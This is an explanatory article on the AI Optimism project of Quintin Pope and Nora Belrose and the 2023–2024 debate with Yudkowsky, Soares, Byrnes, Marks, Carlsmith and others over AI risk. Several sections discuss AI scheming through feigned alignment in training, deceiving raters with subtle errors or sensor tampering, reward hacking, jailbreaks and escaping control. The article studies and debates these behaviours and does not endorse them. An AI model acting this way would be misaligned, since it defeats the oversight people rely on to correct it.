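# The AI Optimism project of Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose

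## The dispute before the project: Pope's and Belrose's objections in 2023

AI Optimism was a project of two machine-learning researchers, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who thought artificial intelligence was far less likely to destroy humanity than its best-known critics did. They launched it in November 2023 with a website and an essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk at about 1%. Both had spent much of that year arguing for this view on web forums, mostly against Eliezer Yudkowsky.

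Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science. According to *The conscience of AI*, a February 2024 profile from Oregon State University, he moved from physics to AI around 2019 because he feared the technology was on course to end badly, but his own research on language models calmed him. Belrose led work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes open models. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares now leads, and started LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place.

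### Training, and the case for doom

The dispute depends on how people make modern AI systems. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the network's error L would change if each weight w moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Developers first train language models this way to predict text, then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

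Alignment means getting an AI system to have the aims and behaviour its makers intend. A person's P(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. People define the event differently, so their estimates are not always comparable.

Yudkowsky thinks AI is almost certain to cause an existential catastrophe. In a February 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, he described superintelligence as something that beats all of human civilisation at every cognitive task. He thought it could arrive abruptly, as Go programs had gone from matching professionals to beating the world champion within about a year. He argues that possible minds vary enormously and human minds are a tiny part of the range, so a new mind will not share human aims by chance. He also argues that developers cannot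 use gradient descent to instil those aims, because it selects for outward performance and does not determine which inner goals produce it. His main evidence is evolution, which optimised humans only to pass on their genes but produced creatures who love ice cream and use contraception.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the problem gets worse as systems improve, in passages that Byrnes (2025) collects in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. A wrong belief gets corrected when its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that happened to fit the training cases. They therefore expect abilities to carry over to new situations better than alignment does, and they expect no second try if a superintelligence turns out to have the wrong goals.

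### Pope's reply to the Bankless interview

Pope replied to Yudkowsky on LessWrong on 21 March 2023 with *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope 2023). He argued that Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking existing alignment methods hopeless did not hold up, but he proposed no new method. He called himself an "alignment insider" and put his estimate of doom at "around 5%", the figure that readers quote, though he did not define "doom". By February 2024 he was telling Oregon State University that the chance of "pure AI doom" was below 1%, which may reflect the narrower wording as well as a change of mind.

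The LessWrong user Vaniver wrote the most thorough reply, which went through the post point by point. Pope answered several times.

One of Pope's early objections concerned the space of possible minds. He argued that real high-dimensional data almost never fills the space available to it, but lies along thin, tangled strands. He expected the same of the minds that people could build soon, since few learning methods work well and most of the training data is human writing. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million. Vaniver thought this was compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because if minds vary along 40 dimensions and humans differ from one another on only three, humans still occupy a corner of the space. Pope replied that data shapes a mind more than architecture does, so training on human data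 can bring a system close to people in the respects that matter for values. The 40-parameter result supports him only in part, because it concerns one network learning one task and does not show how far the goals of two very different systems might diverge.

The ice cream example occupied both sides longer. Pope divided any learning system into three levels, and said that Yudkowsky had mixed them up.

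| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations |

Evolution acts on the top level, and gradient descent on the middle one. A person who eats ice cream gets a reward from circuits specified by the genome, and learns to want more. Pope considered this ordinary reinforcement learning with an unsurprising result. He also treated people today as a new training run on different data, rather than as a model trained on the savannah and then deployed in a supermarket. He drew the lesson "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", but admitted that this might be hard because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know.

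Vaniver asked whether this amounted to telling developers to use the true reward function. Pope said he was not proposing anything, only denying that the example illustrated a relevant failure. Vaniver then granted that an agent doing what it was rewarded for has not developed a strange inner goal, but expected developers to reward the wrong things anyway, for simplicity or by oversight. The problem then lies in the reward rather than inside the system, and Pope's argument does little to solve it there. The example also had a factual flaw. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *My Objections* worked out that honey poured over animal fat has at least twice the sugar and fat of ice cream, so people cannot simply be seeking the most of both. Someone replied, conceding the point and arguing that it made the analogy stronger, since nobody could have predicted ice cream by any simple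 means.

Pope also criticized what Yudkowsky calls the security mindset, which treats alignment like computer security, where any flaw is fatal because someone will find it. He noted that machine learning models tolerate crude changes. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss, or add together the weight changes from training on two different tasks and get a model that does both. More importantly, he argued, the training process contains no adversary. A security measure that stops 99% of attacks soon stops none, because attackers adapt, whereas a training method that yields good values 99% of the time keeps its success rate. Vaniver objected that training produces an intelligence, and that choosing the wrong data or objective creates the adversary. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. They disagree about how many of the available combinations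 of data and objective lead to such a system, and Vaniver thinks most of them do.

Pope and Vaniver also disagreed about whether present alignment methods will keep working. Yudkowsky's test of alignment is to have an AI duplicate a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. Pope thought the test was misconceived, because models learn behaviour in proportion to the examples available and nobody has examples of strawberry duplication. Vaniver replied that all ambitious uses of AI will require new science of this kind, and doubted that the techniques that keep a chatbot polite would keep a biology system from killing patients. Pope saw no obstacle to applying RLHF to the biology system's own actions, but neither of them had a way to settle the question in 2023.

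Yudkowsky himself wrote only briefly, remarking that the post was long and asking for its strongest point. Pope named the passage on self-improvement but said he most wanted an answer on evolution. In the interview, Yudkowsky had said that the Go programs advanced so fast even though they don't get smarter as they run, and Pope had objected that models do get smarter in training. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misunderstood him and that he meant GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope added the correction to the post but rejected the corrected claim too. He argued that developers choose to separate acting from learning and could have programmed AlphaGo Zero to update after every move. He also argued that researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, without any huge gain in how much they learned from each example. Yudkowsky also thought an unscripted podcast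 was a poor target and suggested an item from his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Pope pointed out that he had answered item 16, on evolution, seven months earlier.

### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Three weeks later, Pope wrote about evolution again, this time about its use in predicting the speed of AI progress. Soares had coined the term "sharp left turn" for a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far but its alignment does not. The standard illustration is human history. Our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for a very long time. Then, within a period that was very short by evolutionary standards, people became able to reach the Moon, and by then they were no longer pursuing genetic fitness.

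Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributed the jump in human capabilities to culture, which let people pass on what they learned. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned in its lifetime died with it. Only genes passed to the next generation, and natural selection adjusts those slightly once per generation. Pope assumed, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of this learning, some 120,000 updates carry over for every one that evolution makes, so he estimated that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. On his account, culture could produce the jump without a sudden improvement in brains.

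Pope argued that AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to recover. They use most of their computing power on one large training run, in which gradient descent stores the learning directly in the weights, and comparatively little on an outer search over designs. Each new model starts from scratch, but its training uses several times more computation than the last model's. If each run used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together would amount to about a ninth of the newest, so recovering what was learned in them would change little. To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised, which Pope compared to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps.

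He still thought a fast takeoff was possible, because AIs could speed up AI research or gather their own training data. He expected alignment methods to survive faster AI research. He considered eight such methods and eleven recent capability advances, foresaw no catastrophic interference between any pair, and urged researchers to measure it. AIs gathering their own training data worried him more, because data affects a model's values in a way that architecture does not.

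In September 2023 the essay won the $50,000 first prize in a contest on AI worldviews run by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The prize prompted a long rebuttal from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). Mowshowitz found the three conditions arbitrary. He argued that an inner learner need only be better than the process supervising it, by any factor, and need not be deliberate. He also thought Pope's two routes to fast takeoff closely resembled culture, since humans too worked out how to train other humans and prepared better material for them to learn from. Many copies of a human-level researcher running at machine speed could bring a jump of several orders of magnitude, which was "a sharp enough left turn" for him. He objected that the eight methods had worked on models of similar ability, while the pessimists'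 claim concerns much stronger ones. Finally, he argued that if civilisation had risen gradually over millions of years, with people consciously maximising their genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring, so what actually happened must be some evidence for concern.

Pope replied that the human jump supports Soares's argument only if it was very likely given some general feature of optimisation that produces sharp left turns, and very unlikely without one. He held that the waste and its repair made the jump almost certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the jump does not change the odds that such a feature exists. He added that the three conditions described only a repeat of the human mechanism, and that a fast takeoff becomes a sharp left turn only if alignment breaks at the same moment. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read some passages too broadly, but he still expected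 large enough gains in ability to break every known alignment technique.

Pope's reasoning is valid on the narrow question, provided that cultural transmission explains the whole jump, but that premise is weak. His figures are assumptions, and a commenter under the essay observed that humans made a second leap with farming, long after they had culture. Byrnes argued that people make progress not only by passing ideas on but also by judging which ones make sense and building on those that survive. An AI that gained these abilities could advance far beyond existing knowledge even if its training had none of evolution's waste. The claim that the world corrects beliefs but not goals also does not depend on human history, so rejecting the analogy would not refute it.

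### The debate on a pause

By then the dispute had extended to policy. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in September the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on a pause. Belrose argued there that a pause would probably backfire, because alignment researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 and weaker models, while capabilities work would go underground or move to countries with looser rules. Belrose also argued that chips would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause the jump in ability that its supporters feared.

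Pope's contribution, "AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse", appeared on 21 September. He thought AI was easier to control than people, so he worried about who would control it. He wanted policymakers to avoid measures that would concentrate the technology in fewer hands. A few months later, he told Oregon State University that AI could make censorship more effective and freeze a society's values.

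## "AI is easy to control": the November 2023 essay and its critics

Pope and Belrose opened their website with the essay "AI is easy to control", which made their full case that AI is easier to control than people. They used "control" to mean the ability to shape what an AI does, chiefly through training. They argued that developers have far more control over AIs than parents have over children or employers have over employees, and that this control will grow quickly because AIs are easy to experiment on. They added that if future systems think too fast for people to supervise, developers can still give them human values.

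Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong user, thought this order misdescribed the worry. In *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he wrote that people fear a capable system with the wrong goals, and that hardly anyone fears a superintelligence that shares human values but escapes human control. For these critics, then, the fallback matters more than the main argument.

### White-box optimisation

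Pope and Belrose called AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". Suppose a network has a billion weights. A developer runs an example through it, measures the error L, and works backwards through the layers using the chain rule. This backward pass gives all billion derivatives ∂L/∂w at once and takes about twice as much computation as running the example forwards. Someone who could only change weights and watch the result would need about a billion runs to get the same information, because they would have to nudge each weight separately by a small amount ε, run the example again and calculate (L(w + ε) − L(w))/ε. Nudging all the weights together in a random direction takes far fewer runs, but it typically changes the error only about one thirty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the error worse.

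Parents have even fewer tools. They can use role models, rewards and punishments, but they cannot calculate which synapses to change, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. Most people still turn out reasonably pro-social, so Pope and Belrose expected the much better tools for shaping AI to give much better results.

After skimming the essay, Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them. He thought interpretability research was too slow, and he expected that researchers who understood a network would notice how inefficient it was and build a more capable one before they had learned to align either. Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He argued that gradient descent works better than trial and error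 even for a developer who has no idea how the network works.

Pope was right about what the argument was, but the argument does not answer Yudkowsky's objection that a low error does not determine the network's inner goals. To check those goals, developers need either some understanding of the network or very good tests. In a later memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It is concerned partly because automated processes "grow" modern AIs and nobody designs them.

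In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) suggested that everyone stop using the terms "white box" and "black box". He hoped both sides could agree that explaining why a language model wrote "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades, whereas aircraft designers can usually explain an aeroplane's quirks quickly. He hoped they could also agree that developers can read every weight and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. He did not think either fact was enough to make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

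Pope and Belrose also made the bolder claim that gradient descent would dismantle an AI's secret plan to kill its developers, because the network could use the same circuitry to improve its performance. Samin called this false, arguing that an AI with an unrelated goal would see that it needed a high score to survive training, and would get one. Gradient descent would then improve its ability to score and leave the goal unchanged. Byrnes pointed out that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, though he suspected that brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire.

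In a comment under Byrnes's post, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks partly agreed, saying that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a network to maintain reasoning that does not help it earn reward. But training changes a circuit only to the extent that doing so lowers the error. It is therefore much more likely to remove an elaborate plot that takes up capacity than a bad goal that leads to the same answers as a good one.

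### Tests and simulated environments

Developers choose everything an AI reads or sees during training. They can also run an experiment, restore the system to its exact earlier state and run a different experiment, so it has no chance to adapt. Psychologists can't do either with people. Pope had also argued in September 2023 that nobody would pay $50 million for a method of perfectly controlling one person, but that the same price would be a bargain for an AI because the method would work on every copy.

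Soares thought such tests would not work for long, because an advanced AI would find ways to tell a simulated opportunity from a real one. Its good behaviour in a simulation would then not show what it would do with a real chance to escape. He also doubted that people would get their first theory of artificial minds right. Newtonian mechanics had passed every test for two centuries and still failed at high energies. Physicists could correct it, but he expected no second try with a superintelligence. Pope did not address this objection in his reply to Soares.

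Byrnes questioned how much developers gain by controlling an AI's sensory inputs, since a person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed, and a future AI might do the same. Belrose replied that developers could interrupt such reasoning, force the AI to explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. Belrose considered full control of the inputs obviously valuable, even for a system that spends a long time thinking on its own.

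They also disagreed about systems that keep learning after release. Byrnes argued that once such a system had read the morning newspaper, its weights would differ from those the developers had tested, so the test results would be open to question. Belrose suggested including the learning in the tests by letting the AI learn for a while in various environments and seeing what happens. Continuous learning is less stable, but Belrose expected the instability to damage abilities as well as alignment, and wanted a specific argument that it would hurt alignment more, in ways developers would not notice. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought that anyone who had studied his mind this closely for a year could still predict him after he read a newspaper. Byrnes answered that the right comparison was to how a person changes over years, because he expected AIs to work like startup founders, who constantly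 have to master jobs they have never done.

Repeatable tests are an advantage for any behaviour that shows up in tests. Most of that advantage remains despite Soares's objection, but the objection applies to the case that matters most for extinction, because nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world and then reset it.

### Human values

Pope and Belrose argued that human values must be fairly simple, because almost everyone in a society shares its basic values and children learn them within a few years. Science, by contrast, can become very complicated because specialists divide the work. Language models in 2023 could already judge the morality of complicated actions. Pope and Belrose therefore predicted that AIs would learn values early, and that an AI which learned morality first "will want to help us ensure it stays moral" as it became more powerful.

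Soares thought this confused knowing what people want with caring about it. Nobody disputed that a superintelligence could work out what people want. He imagined an AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might reproduce von Neumann's reasoning perfectly and use it to conclude that it was not human and should find out what its own motives were.

Pope replied that he and Belrose had been writing about the order in which networks learn concepts, and about which concepts come to drive their decisions. He argued that human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decision-making, so an AI would be aligned before it could destroy civilisation by itself. One commenter objected that the essay's examples were still about judging actions and grasping moral rules. Another thought GPT-4 had already gone beyond that, because it carries out the tasks people give it. This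 commenter argued that someone in trouble would take a stranger's help as some evidence that the stranger cared, but admitted that this was not very strong evidence about future systems.

Samin responded more directly to Pope's point about timing. He expected training to replace a network's early, messy algorithms with more general and capable ones, and saw no reason why the new ones should have the same goals. If he was right, learning morality first would not be enough. He also thought children were a poor comparison, because they are born with drives much like their parents'. An alien child born to love sorting pebbles could learn a human language from rewards and still care mostly about pebbles.

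Byrnes agreed about children. He credited evolution for their kindness, and thought crediting their parents was almost as absurd as crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts. He argued that the innate drives behind compassion might take only a few hundred lines of code, but that nobody knows what those lines are and RLHF does not recover them. RLHF instead approximates adult preferences, which differ from innate drives as an adult's sense of humour differs from the brain circuits that make a baby laugh. Byrnes presented this as a narrow correction and allowed that RLHF might capture adult preferences well.

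Marks was more worried about what raters reward. He accepted that an AI should be able to imitate human value judgements faithfully, but people can also give high ratings to answers that only look good. A capable system could score better than an honest one by inserting errors too subtle for raters to notice, or by tampering with the sensors they rely on. Pope and Belrose emphasized inductive bias, a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Marks argued that this cannot help much here, because the deceptive solution fits the reward better.

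He also described a case where the two solutions do fit equally well. Suppose raters press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer pleases them. During training, "the button was pressed" and "the human was happy" always go together, and both ideas would be simple for an AI with a detailed picture of the world. Marks thought it was not obvious which one the AI would come to value. Both problems could also appear suddenly as models grow, because training can't reinforce fooling the raters until a model is able to fool them, or valuing the button until the model has learned that the button exists. Developers could stop training before that point, but Marks wanted better evidence that the model's values would be robust by then.

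This is a stronger objection than Soares's because it applies even if human values are easy to learn, as Pope argues. Training that keeps rewarding the appearance of good work could still push a system away from values it learned early.

### Successive generations of AI

Marks was not sure that he and Pope and Belrose were worried about the same systems. He too was very optimistic about models not much smarter than the smartest humans. For more capable systems, Pope and Belrose argued that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, so the process "can continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability".

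Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought this worked only if each generation could make the next one share its aims. Developers might achieve something weaker, monitoring and restricting a new system well enough to prevent it from causing a catastrophe while they use it. His counterexample was a world in which every AI smarter than humans only pretends to be aligned, and turns on people once they give it tasks they can hardly check. Control could still fail at that point even if the safeguards had worked at every earlier step.

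The chain also has to be very reliable. If ten handovers each have an independent 99% chance of success, the whole chain fails about 10% of the time. To keep the total risk at 1%, each handover can fail only about once in a thousand attempts. Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose, and asked them for a concrete proposal.

Samin thought the plan was hopeless. He had always expected weak AIs to be able to oversee other weak AIs, and he did not think their success at this showed that they could oversee a superhuman one. He also argued that any system able to do the hard parts of alignment research quickly would be superhuman, so developers would need to have aligned it already. Commenters replied that people break difficult proofs into easier lemmas, and that checking research usually takes less work than producing it.

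Greenblatt was more hopeful. He thought AIs at roughly human level could speed up safety research considerably, because they would work fast and be cheap to copy, and he was somewhat optimistic if developers could delay for one to three years at the critical moment. But he put the risk of catastrophic misalignment from such systems at around 15% on the default path, since companies would run enormous numbers of them at high speed.

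### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Pope and Belrose considered jailbreaks a method of control, so they did not accept them as evidence that AI is hard to control. Pope had written in September that whoever influenced a model last generally controls it, and that blaming the model is like watching a ping-pong match and concluding that the balls have an inherent tendency to turn around.

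Marks did not understand the argument. In his view, a developer who wants a chatbot never to say anything racist, whatever the prompt, has failed to align it if a little pressure makes it do so, though the attacker may have succeeded. He blamed the failure partly on drives left over from pretraining, such as continuing a text the way web pages usually continue. A commenter defended the essay by arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak.

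Pope and Belrose were right that a jailbreak does not show an AI pursuing its own aims, and Samin said that people worried about extinction do not use jailbreaks as an argument anyway. But a jailbreak does show that training failed to produce the behaviour the developer wanted on inputs the developer did not choose, which make up most of a model's inputs once it is public.

### AI unlike the language models of 2023

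Byrnes considered his points about white boxes and children secondary. One of his two main objections was that Pope and Belrose had drawn their evidence from current language models, which would make it worthless if powerful AI worked differently. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, to work more like a brain. In this design, one component chooses actions, another learns to predict how much reward they will bring, and a model of the world lets the system plan.

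Byrnes listed several differences that he thought mattered for safety:

- A language model fresh from pretraining imitates people automatically, since it writes the words it predicts. A person who watches someone else move has only predicted sights and sounds, and still needs a reason to copy the movement.
- Brains keep expecting something separate from wanting it. In a language model, Byrnes saw no clear difference between expecting the next word and wanting it.
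- A person who thinks about a hard problem for ten minutes learns along the way, and needs what they learned in the first five minutes for the next five. The language models of 2023 did not change their weights while they worked.

He asked Pope and Belrose to say that they would disavow the essay if future AI was trained in a substantially different way. They could still argue that the new kind was easy to control, but they would have to do so in a new essay. He was concerned that people building other kinds of AI were already taking reassurance from the original. He found many of the essay's claims plausible if powerful AI did resemble current language models, but he found the pessimists' claims plausible in that case too.

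Belrose, who had not consulted Pope, answered, "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM". Belrose argued that the arguments would hold as long as developers aligned the system with some kind of white-box optimisation, and that even developers limited to prompts would be better off than people trying to control other people, because the developers could run many controlled experiments. Belrose did not see why the differences in how brains imitate mattered for safety, and denied that brains separate beliefs from desires cleanly.

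Belrose's answer works for the argument about gradient descent, because developers can use gradient descent on many kinds of network. It works less well for the argument about values, because a system that learned mainly by pursuing rewards in the world might not encounter human morality as early as one that learned from human writing. Byrnes was particularly worried that someone might decide language models are safe, add open-ended reinforcement learning to make them more powerful, and never ask whether the original reasons for thinking them safe still applied.

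### The 1% estimate

Byrnes's other main objection was that AI might take over even if controlling it were technically easy, because some people would choose not to. Some would build an AI that badly wanted to make money or win a war. Others would think it wrong to create minds with no aspirations of their own, and a few would be content for AI to replace humanity. If such a system was capable enough, and its desires outweighed its habits of obedience, he expected it to escape permanently. Whether humanity survived would then depend on regulation, and on whether attack or defence had the advantage. Byrnes saw plenty of room for disagreement about this, but did not think anyone could consider it carefully and arrive at 1%.

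Belrose replied that the 1% left out "misuse-flavored failure modes". Byrnes, answering another commenter, did not think "misuse" was the right word for a case where a researcher, without wanting anyone to die, ignores good practice and creates an AI that kills everyone. He would call that an accident. If the 1% leaves out such accidents as well, it estimates only how likely AI is to escape developers who take proper care, which is a much narrower claim than a 1% risk of human extinction from AI.

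Belrose gave reasons for thinking the wider risk was low too. Belrose argued that good people have more or less kept bad people under control for millennia, and expected good AIs to do the same with rogue ones. Commenters raised the slave trade and the conquistadors as counterexamples. Belrose also leaned towards thinking defence would have the advantage, mainly because AI would centralise power. Pope had warned policymakers against that centralisation two months earlier.

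In *AI #41*, his newsletter of 7 December 2023, Mowshowitz agreed that a 1% risk would be acceptable if the figure was right. But he thought the figure required optimism about competition as well as about training. He argued that people who hand more of their decisions to AIs will tend to outcompete those who do not, and that the AIs best at gaining resources and copying themselves will spread. Humans could therefore lose out even if every developer had a working method of alignment. Belrose had written that misaligned AIs were always going to exist, as misaligned humans do, and that any serious attempt to prevent them would have increased the risk of tyranny. Mowshowitz could not see how anyone could give humanity a 99% chance in such a world.

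The AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed with much of the essay but was still very pessimistic. According to *AI #41*, Critch thought there were several ideas for controlling AGI and put the chance of losing control of the first AGI at 10%, but the overall chance of doom at 85%. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimated a 35% chance of extinction through loss of control of an early AGI, and a further 50% chance that people would keep control at first but gradually hand the economy over to machines. In the second case, automated industries would no longer need humans, who would die out by about 2050 through pollution, exhausted resources or war.

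| Estimate | Probability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and Belrose, 2023 | About 1% | Human extinction from AI, excluding misuse |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | About 15% | Catastrophic misalignment of roughly human-level AIs on the default path |
| Critch, 2023 | 10% | Losing control of the first AGI |
| Critch, 2023 | 85% | Doom from AI overall |
| Critch, 2024 | 35% + 50% | Extinction through early loss of control, plus extinction through gradually ceding the economy |

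Critch's 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of how much easy control would reduce the risk of human extinction. In the 65% of cases without an early loss of control, humanity still dies out about 77% of the time (50 divided by 65). If a perfect control technique prevented every early loss of control, and those cases then faced the same 77% risk, the total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%.

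## The argument about scheming, and the evidence from 2024 to 2026

The 1% estimate depended on the assumption that training gives AIs good aims. Belrose defended that assumption in January 2024 in online exchanges with Yudkowsky and the researcher Jessica Taylor.

### Friendly habits

Yudkowsky had been arguing that a model trained to write like nice people need not be nice. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky in that month's newsletter, *AI #46*, asking people to imagine a prisoner who gets food for correctly guessing the next word someone will say, and an electric shock for guessing wrong. The prisoner could become very good at this without picking up anyone's character. Belrose replied that alien minds were about as likely to arise in neural networks as Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains that form by chance from randomly moving particles. Belrose thought nearly all of the many possible ways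 to set a network's weights produce the same simple behaviour. Belrose also pointed out that larger networks can hold more possible mechanisms, so they should generalise worse if Yudkowsky is right, but they don't. Mowshowitz answered that larger networks get better at the task developers score, which may differ from the task developers care about.

The following week, Belrose explained that training should instead use the reward to "directly chisel friendly behavioral dispositions into the system". Belrose never wanted a model to pursue the reward itself, because a reward is only a rough stand-in for what people want. A model that pursued it would end up reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing what its makers wanted. Belrose considered friendly dispositions easy to learn and expected many different, imperfect training methods to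 produce them.

Yudkowsky asked which methods would do this, and Belrose pointed to a public code library for training models on human preferences. Yudkowsky took this to mean only that current models are fairly good at predicting what makes users click thumbs-up. Belrose disagreed, saying that language models follow habits that people tend to like, rather than predicting the click and then aiming for it. When someone asked what difference that made, Belrose answered that an AI that aimed for the click would hack its reward if it had the opportunity, while one that followed such habits would not.

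Taylor doubted that developers could count on getting the second kind, because gradient descent finds a model that scores well, and whether that model has goals depends on the details. Planning often improves the score, as it does for a program that plays StarCraft, and a system that predicts people well enough must contain something that works like human planning. Belrose agreed that such a system would behave much as humans do, but argued that judging a plan by its features is usually easier and more reliable than predicting its consequences, so real agents plan less than theorists suppose.

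Yudkowsky disputed the related idea that training would remove any desire that did not serve performance. Brains use energy for every computation, yet evolution left humans with many desires besides passing on their genes. He argued that brains achieved genetic fitness through those desires, so there was no waste to remove. A neural network performs the same multiplications whatever it is computing, so he expected even less pressure to remove such desires in AI.

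Mowshowitz found Belrose's distinction somewhat hopeful, because a model running on habit would not look for ways to cheat. But developers tune the habits to ratings, so he expected the model to drift towards whatever raters reward, including what they reward by mistake. He also thought Belrose's point about computation worked against her argument. If weak systems rely on habits because planning takes too much computation, then systems with more computing power will plan more. He compared them to top athletes who relearn basic skills from first principles once ordinary practice stops helping.

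### The counting argument

Scheming means that an AI pretends to be aligned during training in order to pursue other goals later. In a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith gave two versions of an argument for expecting it. In the strict version, only fairly specific goals make a model behave well in training for honest reasons, whereas almost any long-term goal could make it behave well as a schemer, since getting through training would help it pursue that goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a hazier version, in which he claimed only that a model could become a schemer in many ways and that the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

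In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. A network that generalises must follow a fairly specific rule on inputs outside its training data, whereas one that has memorised that data can do anything on them. More memorisers are therefore possible, and by the logic of counting, training should produce them, but it usually does not.

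The count is lopsided even in a small example. An input of 10 bits can take 2^10 = 1,024 values. A yes/no function gives one of two answers for each value, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Suppose a developer supplies the right answers for 512 of the inputs. That leaves 2^512 functions that fit those answers but differ on the other 512 inputs, and only one of them is right everywhere. A function picked at random from this set would get about half of the unseen inputs right, and fewer than one in 10^80 would get 90% of them right. Yet if the true rule is simple, such as "yes if more than five bits are 1", a trained network will often do very well on the unseen inputs.

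It can do so because of the inductive bias of gradient descent, which helps only if it suits the true rule. If someone had filled in all 1,024 answers by tossing a coin, no training method would get more than half of the unseen ones right on average.

Belrose and Pope gave the real example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. They also cited Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on the test data, and their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalised well. So bad solutions exist close to good ones, but ordinary training does not find them.

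The essay argues that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when nobody has a reason to favour one. The rule's results depend on how one divides the possibilities. It works when applied to the six faces of a die, but when applied to every orientation in space, it implies that dice would often come to rest on a corner.

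Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that an AI has one component that holds its goal and a separate one that pursues whatever goal is there. They thought networks learn many habits for different situations, which people then describe as a goal. They imagined a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second model picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argued that searching through more plans would turn up ones that exploit flaws in the second model, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital. This is a good argument against scheming, but the hospital's system would still exploit flaws in how its plans are scored.

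Pope and Belrose concluded that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously was "perhaps 0.1% or less". Besides attacking the counting argument, they briefly gave some reasons to think scheming unlikely. One was that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed.

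### Replies to the essay

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but thought it proved less than the essay claimed. He imagined a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all he knew was that Bob ate out there on Saturday, Chinese would be a sensible guess. Suppose he then learned that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have favoured the cinema, but that mistake is little reason to change the guess about the restaurant. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes them generalise also works against schemers, and Carlsmith did not think the essay had shown this. A schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, and if networks generalise because they prefer simple functions, a schemer's goal might be very simple.

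He added that some arguments for scheming do not rely on counting alone. A model might pick up an unintended goal during training, as humans did during evolution, and later realise that behaving well would protect that goal.

In a later comment, Byrnes made the related point that a capable enough schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so the training data cannot distinguish between possible goals. But he agreed that counting arguments carry negligible weight for systems that cannot yet scheme in this way.

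Another commenter suspected that networks generalise today because researchers worked hard to stop them overfitting, or memorising their training data. Before researchers found the right techniques, it would have been reasonable to expect overfitting, and the commenter thought people were now in the same position with scheming. The two problems differ, though, because researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on data held back from training, and a schemer would pass that test.

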